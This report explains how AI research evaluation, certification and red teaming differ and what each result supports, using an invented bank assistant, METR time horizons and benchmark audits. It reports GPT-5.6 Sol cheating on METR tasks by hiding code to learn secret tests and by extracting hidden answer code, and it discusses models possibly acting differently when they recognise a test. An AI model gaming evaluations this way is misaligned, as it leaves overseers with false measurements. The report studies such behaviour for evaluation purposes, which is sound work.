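# Research Evaluation, Certification and Operational Red Teaming of AI Systems: What Each Test Result Supports

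## Three purposes of testing an AI system

Testing an AI system means running it under chosen conditions and recording what it does. People do this for three purposes. In research evaluation, researchers test to learn something, such as whether one model refuses dangerous requests more reliably than another. In certification, an independent body tests a product, or examines test results, in order to state formally that the product meets a written requirement. In operational red teaming, a product's owner authorises people to attack it so that its weaknesses can be repaired before a real attacker finds them.

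Research evaluation, certification and operational red teaming can use the same prompts and software and produce similar-looking numbers, so people reuse results for statements the tests were not designed to support. For example, a percentage from a research paper ends up in a compliance file, or a security team's clean report ends up in a sales brochure. A result's licensed claim is the strongest statement it supports, given how the test was designed and conducted. Any stronger claim needs further premises.

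### Models, systems and the words for testing them

The object of an AI test is either a model or a system. The two are easy to confuse, partly because documents that should distinguish them often don't. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions are least clear about the boundary between models and systems. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the specification of the computation that uses those numbers). A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other parts. A chat service is therefore a system, because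 it combines a model with written instructions, filters, perhaps a search tool, and a box for the user to type in.

Sun and colleagues discuss the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had brought out the behaviour.

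If a filter stops a harmful request before it reaches the model, a test of the system records a safe outcome without showing how the model would have responded. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience at Microsoft to warn that attacks that work on a bare model may not work on the finished product. They also warn that testers who ignore the product's filters, databases and cloud services will probably miss weaknesses that an adversary could use.

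"Evaluation" has the loosest meaning of the three terms. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, define it as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems, and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls it an umbrella term and criticizes its use as the name of a single method with a single standard of proof. Certifiers and red teams also evaluate systems in this broad sense, so this report uses the narrower term "research evaluation".

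A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, so that every model faces the same conditions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to a student sitting an exam in class. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) briefly defines red teaming as methodically probing a system as an adversary would, though usage of the term varies a good deal. A red teamer can build the next prompt on an attack that partly worked, whereas benchmark items stay the same regardless of the model's earlier answers.

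An audit is a systematic, documented examination of a company, process or system against stated criteria. An auditor may spend weeks on records and interviews without ever prompting the model, and the audit may or may not lead to a certificate. ISO, the international standards organisation, explains certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. In the formal vocabulary that Gaia-X's *Certification* reproduces, this is a "third-party attestation". ISO describes testing separately, as determining one or more characteristics of an object, and gives blood tests as its example. A laboratory can measure your cholesterol without anyone certifying that you are healthy. Similarly, a test of an AI system can supply evidence for a certificate, but someone must still decide whether that evidence shows that the system meets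 the requirement.

### What separates the purposes

The table sets the three practices side by side in their plain forms. Real projects mix them.

| | Research evaluation | Certification | Operational red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is true of this model or system, or how do several compare? | Does this object meet this written requirement? | How could a given kind of adversary defeat this deployment? |
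| Who asks | Researchers, wherever they work | A seller, buyer or public authority in need of an independent statement | The owner of the deployment |
| Object of the test | Whatever suits the question: a model, a system, or several of either | One named version, configuration and use | The whole deployment, with its tools, filters and surroundings |
| Who chooses the method | The researcher, who may revise it as understanding grows | The authors of the scheme or standard, before testing starts | The red team, within the limits that the owner authorises |
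| What counts as success | A finding that others can check, whichever way it falls | A well-founded decision, whether yes or no | A weakness that the owner can reproduce and repair |
| What comes out | A finding with its conditions, often a number | A certificate with a stated scope, or a refusal | A list of weaknesses, with the steps that exploit them |
| Who acts on it | Other researchers, and developers | Buyers and regulators | The engineers who maintain the product |

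The differences in the method row account for most of the problems discussed later. A researcher who notices halfway through a test that the scoring software counts polite refusals as harmful replies should fix the software, rerun the test and report the change in the paper. A certifier has much less freedom, because the seller and the buyer both rely on the requirement and the procedure staying the same, so any change has to go through the people who maintain the scheme. A red teamer who finds an unexpected weakness should depart from the original plan to pursue it.

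Scope matters for all three purposes, but only certification defines it formally. *Scope of certification*, from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), quotes the ISO/IEC standard for bodies that certify products. Under that standard, the scope identifies the product, the certification scheme, and the standards the product meets, including their publication dates. A research paper may reasonably be less specific about some of these details if it studies a whole family of models.

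Red teaming differs most from research evaluation and certification in what counts as success. A researcher can publish a finding of "no difference", and a certifier can properly issue or refuse a certificate, but a red team that finds nothing has little to report. It looks for a working attack, and one is enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes this sort of red teaming as a type of "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to count how often they occur. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the distinction more bluntly, under the heading "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". They argue that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, but new capabilities can bring harms that nobody has defined. At Microsoft, the red team's task also ends with identifying risks, and separate product teams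 have the resources to deal with them.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red teaming as part of test, evaluation, verification and validation, and cites CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, for that view. This seems right as a classification of methods. Red teaming still has its own column here because the classification doesn't establish who asked for an exercise or what they will do with the outcome. A researcher or a certifier can use a red team's methods for their own purposes.

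### One result and three readers

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant that answers questions about accounts and cards. The bank licensed a general-purpose model from a developer and added its own instructions, a filter, and a tool that looks up balances. The bank then tests the assistant with 520 adversarial prompts, which are written to draw out harmful replies. It sends each prompt once, a scorer checks each reply, and none is harmful. Testers call this a null result, meaning that the behaviour they were looking for did not appear.

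The bank is invented, but the number 520 comes from practice. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 items, and Kaur (2026) uses that size for worked examples in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur also points out that a rate of harmful replies, such as the bank's, depends on more than the model. It also depends on how the testers tried to provoke harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who the attacker is and what he can do) and how the testers sampled their trials. A change in any of these may change the rate even if the model stays the same.

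A researcher who wants to know whether the bank's model is safer than a rival can't tell from this result alone. She also needs the rival's replies to the same 520 prompts, with the same instructions, filter and scorer, and she needs to know how many prompts the filter stopped. If it stopped 500, the model itself faced only 20, and the score of zero mostly reflects the filter. If the rival also scores zero, these prompts don't separate the two models, but that doesn't show they are equally safe. The result supports only the claim that the assistant gave no harmful reply to these prompts, in this configuration and with this scorer.

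A certifier compares the same sheet with a written limit, such as at most one harmful reply per thousand adversarial conversations. The limit applies to the rate across all the conversations it covers, most of which nobody has run, and the 520 prompts are only a sample. Whether zero harmful replies in that sample is enough depends on how strict the limit is and whether the prompts resemble the conversations the requirement describes. The certifier also needs to know which version of the assistant the bank tested, whether the filter has changed since, whether the scheme prescribed the prompts or the bank chose them, and whether the scheme accepts a test the bank ran itself. Any of these can also cause the application to fail.

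The bank's security team will probably be the least impressed. It worries about a thief who tries to see another customer's balance, or who hides instructions in the text of a payment for the assistant to read. The people who wrote the public set of harmful requests didn't know about this bank or its balance tool. The list was also fixed, so a near miss on one prompt led to no second attempt. The team learns that these particular attacks failed as written and can spend its time elsewhere, but it doesn't learn of any flaw to repair.

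If one of the 520 replies had been harmful, the researcher would add one to a count, and her comparison would hardly change. The certifier would check whether the requirement tolerates one failure in a sample of that size. The security team, if the reply mattered to the bank, would then have a finding. It could replay the prompt, work out why the filter let it through, and give the engineers a specific problem to fix.

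### How the field describes its own motives

The bank is a made-up case, but Burden and colleagues offer evidence that people who say "evaluation" are often doing different jobs. They collected more than 125 papers and annotated each one by its goals, its methods and its culture. The annotations record, among other things, whether a paper measures performance or safety, whether it reports averages or extremes, whether its tasks are fixed or interactive, who is evaluating, and why. From this they drew six "paradigms", which they present as a map of the field and not as settled categories:

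- Benchmarking, with 72 papers, compares systems on standard tasks.
- The Exploratory paradigm (18 papers) tests hypotheses about how a system behaves.
- The Construct-Oriented paradigm (15) tries to infer underlying abilities from answers, much as psychologists do with people.
- Evals (13) look for unsafe behaviour, often by red teaming.
- TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation (10), seeks guarantees in the tradition of formal software verification.
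- The Real-World Impact paradigm (4) measures what happens when people use a system, often in randomised trials.

A few papers count more than once. The team also chose papers for variety and acknowledges that benchmarking may be overrepresented, so benchmarking's 57% share of the collection is not an estimate for the whole field.

The labels for motive matter more here than the six names. Burden and colleagues sort motives into comparison (which system suits a job best, or how far successive generations have progressed), understanding (why a system behaves as it does) and assurance (under what conditions it works reliably, or how badly it could behave at worst). They sort evaluators into researchers, deployers and regulators by interest rather than employer, so someone at a company who tests out of scientific curiosity counts as a researcher.

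Comparison and understanding fit under research evaluation. Assurance fits certification less well, since a developer can assure itself that a product is reliable without a third party or a written requirement. None of the six paradigms is certification as such, and regulators are not the typical evaluators in any of them. Red teaming appears as a method within Evals. The survey therefore supports the general claim that people use the same terms for tests with different purposes, but it was not designed to confirm a division into research, certification and operational red teaming, and does not confirm one.

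Its best example of the shared vocabulary is the phrase "capability evaluations". Developers and regulators use these evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations that adopt AI use them to find out whether it can take over particular tasks. At the bank, one capability evaluation might test whether the underlying model could help someone write malicious software, and another whether the assistant can explain an overdraft fee. A high score would be a warning on the first test but a good result on the second.

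Burden and colleagues find a similar split in the European Union's AI Act. Article 51(1) refers to evaluating whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", a finding that brings extra duties. One of those duties, in Article 55(1), is to evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The first evaluation measures capability to decide which rules apply, and the second looks for dangers so that the developer can reduce them. A test that is adequate for one purpose may be useless for the other. For example, a high score on a set of hard problems could help to place a model in the regulated class but give its developer almost no information about what to fix.

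The narrower word "evals" is also ambiguous. Burden and colleagues list both assurance and understanding as typical motives in their Evals paradigm, and both researchers and deployers as typical evaluators. A team trying to find out what triggers unsafe replies and a team trying to show that such replies are rare enough for release will both call their work "evals". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that in industry the word most often means benchmark tests, while in other organisations it also covers red teaming and studies with human participants. If the bank announces that its assistant "passed its evals", a listener can't tell whether anyone attacked the assistant, compared it with another, or checked it against a written limit.

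## Research evaluation: from a question to a conditional finding

Before a researcher can measure whether AI models "can do long software tasks," she has to decide what "long" means, which tasks to use, what help the model gets and when an attempt counts as a success. Each decision can change the number she publishes. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has worked on this question through several versions of its test, so its work is a good example of the steps from question to finding.

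### How "long software tasks" becomes a number

METR measures a task's length by how long people need for it. Measuring it by how long the model runs would reward slow models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not continuous running time. A model with an eleven-hour horizon might finish an eleven-hour task in a few minutes, or it might fail at it.

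METR's suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. These tasks are a sample, so someone has to define the wider population of tasks they represent. The estimand is the quantity in that population that a measured number is meant to estimate. In its January post on version 1.1 of the suite, METR (2026) acknowledges that revising the tasks showed how important it is to define that population. The suite covers skills for research and software engineering, so a horizon measured with it applies to tasks of that kind, and a model with a long horizon could still be poor at bookkeeping.

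The researcher then decides how to run the model, usually inside a harness, which is software that gives it the task, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. The researcher also decides how much elicitation to do, meaning how hard to work to bring out an ability that the model has but may not show at once. These choices can greatly change the result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a proprietary harness and 62.7% with a neutral one on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The higher score is relevant to someone asking what Astra can do with software that suits it, and the lower one to someone comparing it with rivals on equal terms.

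Some conditions are easier to overlook. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full instructions that models receive. A model may run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. After 660,000 tokens (the fragments in which models read and write text) it must submit an answer, and at 1,000,000 the conversation ends. A model that needed twice as many tokens to solve a problem would score zero on it, the same as a model that could not solve it at all.

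Scoring also requires judgement, even in mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs were so close to this threshold that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

To get from scored attempts to a time horizon, one can fit a curve. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is

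p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. The estimate of *h* then needs an interval around it, because another sample of tasks would have given a somewhat different curve. The interval covers only this kind of chance variation. If the scorer has made the same mistake throughout, the interval can be narrow and still be in the wrong place.

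### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

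METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, but METR also calculated the horizon with them discarded and with them counted as successes. The last two columns of the table, which are not METR's, show what each horizon would imply about shorter tasks, using the simple curve above with *b* set to 1.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on a one-hour task | Implied success on an eight-hour task |
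|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 92% | 59% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 99% | 90% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported | over 99% | over 97% |

On one-hour tasks, the three horizons imply success rates only a few points apart. Testers need long tasks to distinguish between the horizons, and METR had few. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

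An attempt in which Sol cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. If METR caught all the cheating, the horizon for honest work on these tasks should lie between the result that counts these attempts as failures and the result that counts them as successes. Discarding the attempts assumes that the tasks on which Sol cheated were like the others, which would be wrong if, for instance, Sol cheated more on hard tasks.

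METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The exercise still showed that Sol often cheats under these conditions, and that the scoring rule affected the result far more than the choice between most rival models would have. (Under the standard rule, according to Transformer, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.) Even the cheating rate is conditional, since METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it.

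None of the numbers could have served as a pass mark. Under a rule that let developers release only models with a horizon below 40 hours, Sol would pass if cheating counted as failure and fail under either of the other treatments. Worse, METR's standard rule gives a lower horizon to a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, so cheating would help a model pass a limit meant to hold back very capable models. METR's rule is sensible for research, where a reader can see all three results and the reasons for them, but a pass mark needs one rule that everyone has accepted in advance.

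METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That judgement relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so anyone who quotes it needs to trust those premises too. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. It reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

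### When researchers change the test

If a researcher repairs a faulty test midway, the old and new scores can't be compared unless the researcher reruns the old models on the repaired test. Keeping the faulty test would make the scores consistent with each other, but they would still be inaccurate.

METR has revised its suite repeatedly, partly because models became too capable for it. Version 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, but METR noted at the time that the suite still had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the revised figures that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. METR's older estimate was that they doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. The two rates describe different periods as well as different tasks, so the new tasks don't account for the whole difference.

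In November 2026 METR widened the concept with a new set of capability evaluations relevant to speeding up AI research, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A test limited to tasks that software can check would not have revealed either weakness.

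A fault in a benchmark can also go unnoticed while a whole industry cites its scores. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a bug report or feature request in a public software project. The model reads the request and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published it in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, with three experts to each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

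The company had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the tests required details that were not in the request. For one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for additional features that could not be inferred from the request. Because OpenAI selected problems that were difficult for o3, 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and if none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

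Models had also been exposed to some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This exposure, which researchers call contamination, raises scores, while unfair tests lower them. The two faults also interact, because a model that can reproduce the original fix may supply the function name that an unfair test requires. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

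OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. A human-supervised automated review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some faults raise a model's score, because tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. Subtracting the broken tasks from the total is therefore not enough to correct a score.

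FrontierMath had similar trouble, though Epoch AI could repair it. In May 2026 Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with a thorough human review to follow. On 12 June Epoch released a new version, in which it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. According to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar. The old version was therefore probably adequate for choosing the better of two models, but its scores understated the share of such problems that a model can solve.

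Mechanical checking can remove some of these errors. For a newer benchmark, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof. But the check is reliable only if the formal statement matches the intended problem, and Epoch had AI write 18 of the 68 statements. Epoch acknowledges that errors may remain.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Benchmarks measure what a model produces, but not whether that output helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of this. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off (77 people). In summer 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together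 model the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The preregistered primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed them, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with language models either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

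The interval is wide because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference (its statistical power). At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

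Some results suggest that the language model helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and met that threshold (P = 0.025). Neither result meets the much stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new causal claims. The language-model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

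Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the primary endpoint does, but it measures something different, the effect on a hypothetical average task. The team also chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

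*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating such findings without overreach. Applied to the primary endpoint, it gives roughly this finding: among these novices in one Massachusetts laboratory, access to mid-2025 language models changed completion of the core tasks by an estimated factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. The combined estimate gives some support to the claim that the average benefit per task was modest, probably no more than a factor of 2.6. The trial does not show that language models made no difference, and it provides little evidence about later models or people skilled in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

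The conditions also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to ChatGPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, although *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to keep the model version fixed. The trial therefore tested a changing set of models that three companies offered that summer. On the second day, the team also added an easier standard for the preliminary pipetting task, because so few participants had met the original one and the rest couldn't move on to the other tasks. The team reported this change, which was reasonable because a trial can't measure anything about the core tasks if nobody reaches them.

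### What a trial, a benchmark and a red-team exercise each allow

According to Hong and colleagues, the leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The benchmarks and the trial measure different things, which is why their results seem to conflict. A benchmark can show that a model answered particular questions better than particular experts did. Experts wrote many of those questions in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

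A randomised trial supports a causal claim. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average except for their access to language models, so a sufficiently large difference in results is probably due to that access. CSET distinguishes two kinds of harm that such "uplift" studies can look for. A model might lower the barrier, by making a task quicker or easier, or raise the ceiling, by making a more dangerous outcome possible. Hong and colleagues studied novices, so their results mainly show whether models lower the barrier.

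A single successful red-team attack could show that a public chatbot's safeguards can fail, for instance by getting it to provide a laboratory protocol it should refuse to give. The Hong trial could not have shown this, because the safety classifiers were off. But the attack wouldn't show whether the protocol helps a novice do the lab work, and the number of successful attacks would depend heavily on who was trying. CSET cites a study of planning for biological attacks in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was.

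### Outside the tested setting

Evaluators are cautious about generalizing from their results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told the American broadcaster NPR in September 2026 that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results show much beyond the specific settings tested. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* also cites Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford and says that each step from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together, adds sources of variation to the final result.

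Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons are a case in point. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. He attributes the gap to researchers favouring tasks with a clear right answer, because software can score them, while ordinary work is messier. He credits METR with recognising the gap and working on it. His criticism applies mainly to reading a horizon as a forecast about jobs or research. It does not challenge the horizon as a measurement of how models perform on the tasks in the suite.

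Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, another group that tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. As Transformer explains, Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without saying so, and counting its remarks can't show which.

Evaluators are often short of time as well. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time available. A weak result after four days could mean that the model lacks a capability or that the testers didn't have time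 to bring it out.

Mallen told NPR there is now good evidence that when current AI systems game their tasks, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, called evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, but said it is hard to tell at any given moment whether the evaluations are sufficient.

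## Certification: from a written requirement to an attestation

A certifier has to decide whether an evaluation was sufficient, a question researchers can leave open, because the certifier must either issue or refuse the certificate an applicant has requested.

The vocabulary for this work comes from the testing of manufactured goods. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it as ISO/IEC 17000, whose current edition dates from 2020. The standard treats certification as one kind of conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. Other kinds include testing, inspection and accreditation.

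### The bank's assistant, step by step

Suppose the bank from the opening example applies for a certificate for its assistant under a hypothetical scheme. A scheme is a set of rules that describes the objects it covers, identifies the requirements and sets the assessment method.

The *object* is whatever the requirements apply to, such as a product, a process, a person or an organisation. Here it is release 3.2 of the assistant, which consists of one dated version of the model, its written instructions, the filter and a tool that can read balances but not move money. "The bank's AI" would be too vague, because nobody could later tell whether a change had produced a different object.

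A *specified requirement* is a stated need or expectation. Under ISO/IEC 17000, it can be general or detailed. A 2025 draft of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 17067, gives "safe to use" as an example of a general requirement, but recommends writing requirements as results with limits and tolerances where possible, so that different certifiers apply them the same way. This is hard for ethical requirements. In *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, Corrêa and Mönig (2024) acknowledge that ethical questions depend heavily on context and rarely have easy yes-or-no answers. One of their requirements is that those responsible for a system prioritise preventing and remedying AI's negative impacts, and two honest certifiers could disagree about whether the same bank had done so. The invented scheme therefore uses the narrower limit from the opening example, one harmful reply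 per thousand adversarial conversations, and lists what counts as harmful in an annex.

The draft companion explains *determination*, which has no entry of its own in ISO/IEC 17000, as gathering complete information on whether the object fulfils the requirements. It follows selection, which covers planning and sampling. A laboratory draws 2,995 conversations at random from a large pool that the scheme's owner keeps secret, runs them against release 3.2 and has people check the scoring. The bank wants to submit its earlier test with 520 prompts instead. Under the draft standard, a scheme should state whether it accepts existing results. This scheme doesn't accept them, because the bank chose those prompts itself.

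The laboratory reports no harmful replies. Its report applies only to the conversations it ran, and it is not yet a certificate.

The next step is *review*, in which someone considers whether the sampling and testing were suitable and adequate. The reviewer might notice, for example, that 400 conversations ended with "service busy" because the bank's servers had limited the laboratory's traffic, and that the scorer counted these replies as harmless. They were harmless, but they provide no evidence about the assistant, so the laboratory would have to run those conversations again.

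The *decision* is the conclusion that the evidence has or has not demonstrated that the requirement is fulfilled. The draft standard calls it "the defining activity of conformity assessment". A negative decision may mean only that the evidence was insufficient, not that the assistant is harmful.

*Attestation* is the issue of a statement, based on that decision, that the object fulfils the requirements. The statement can cover the whole object, not just the sampled conversations, so it is a larger claim than the laboratory's. An attestation is a certification if an independent body issues it, and what ISO calls a declaration if the bank does. A consultant's work counts as the bank's own if the consultant acts on the bank's behalf and under its control, so hiring one doesn't necessarily make the attestation a certification. According to ISO, the assurance in such a statement is not in itself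 a legal guarantee.

The certificate might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry on the invented certificate |
|---|---|
| Object | Release 3.2, with its dated model version, instructions, filter and read-only balance tool |
| Requirement | A harmful reply in at most one adversarial conversation per thousand |
| Decision rule | No harmful reply in 2,995 conversations drawn at random from the scheme's pool |
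| Scope of use | Text chat in English with customers who have logged in |
| Validity | 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028 |
| Surveillance | 1,000 new conversations each quarter; any harmful reply opens an investigation |
| Trigger for re-testing | Any change to the model, instructions, filter or tools, or a new type of attack that the scheme's owner adds to the pool |

*Surveillance* means repeating assessment activities to keep the statement valid. If a quarterly check goes badly, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

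Finally, customers may wonder why they should trust the certifier. *Accreditation* is a third party's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of work. The UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, issues it there. UKAS would examine how the certifier trains its reviewers and handles conflicts of interest, but it would not test the assistant.

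### Why the decision rule must come first

ISO/IEC 17000 notes that the requirements for an audit have to be defined beforehand so that the auditors can collect the relevant information. There is also a statistical reason to settle the decision rule in advance.

Suppose the laboratory had run 4,000 conversations and found three harmful replies. That rate, 0.75 per thousand, is below the limit, so the assistant passes if the rule uses the observed rate. But an assistant with a true rate of 1.9 per thousand would give three or fewer harmful replies in about one such test in twenty, so the assistant fails if the rule requires 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. Both rules are defensible, but once the result is known, the bank will find the first more reasonable and a cautious regulator will prefer the second.

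The scheme's actual rule protects customers. An assistant whose true rate is exactly one harmful reply per thousand conversations has a 0.999^2995 chance, or about 5%, of getting through 2,995 conversations without one. But the rule also fails many acceptable products. An assistant that gives a harmful reply only once in 2,000 conversations comfortably meets the requirement, yet it would pass only about 22% of the time. The bank might fairly object to this, but it has to raise the objection with the scheme's owner before the test.

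The rule also has to limit retries. If the bank could take the test ten times, with new conversations each time, and submit only the best result, an assistant exactly at the limit would have a 40% chance of getting a certificate.

Requirements fixed in advance can still be the wrong ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, gives the example of a liquid form of a common American drug for strep throat. In 1937 the drug passed every test its manufacturer required. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. The company shipped 633 crates. The drug contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died.

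### Why a model update can void the result

The bank doesn't control every part of its assistant. If the developer replaces the licensed model with a newer version, the assistant may look the same to customers, but the laboratory won't have tested the new version. It may well be safer, but it may also respond differently to the bank's instructions or give harmful replies that the old filter fails to recognise. The laboratory can't tell from the 2,995 conversations, because they were held with the old model.

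Under the draft of ISO/IEC 17067, each scheme sets how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment. The invented scheme allows no change at all. This rule is easy to apply, but it means the bank loses its certificate if its engineers fix a hole in the filter. A better scheme would let the bank make urgent repairs at once and re-test within, say, ten days. It could also let the developer add features that the assistant never uses. These exceptions have to be written down beforehand so that the bank doesn't decide for itself which changes matter.

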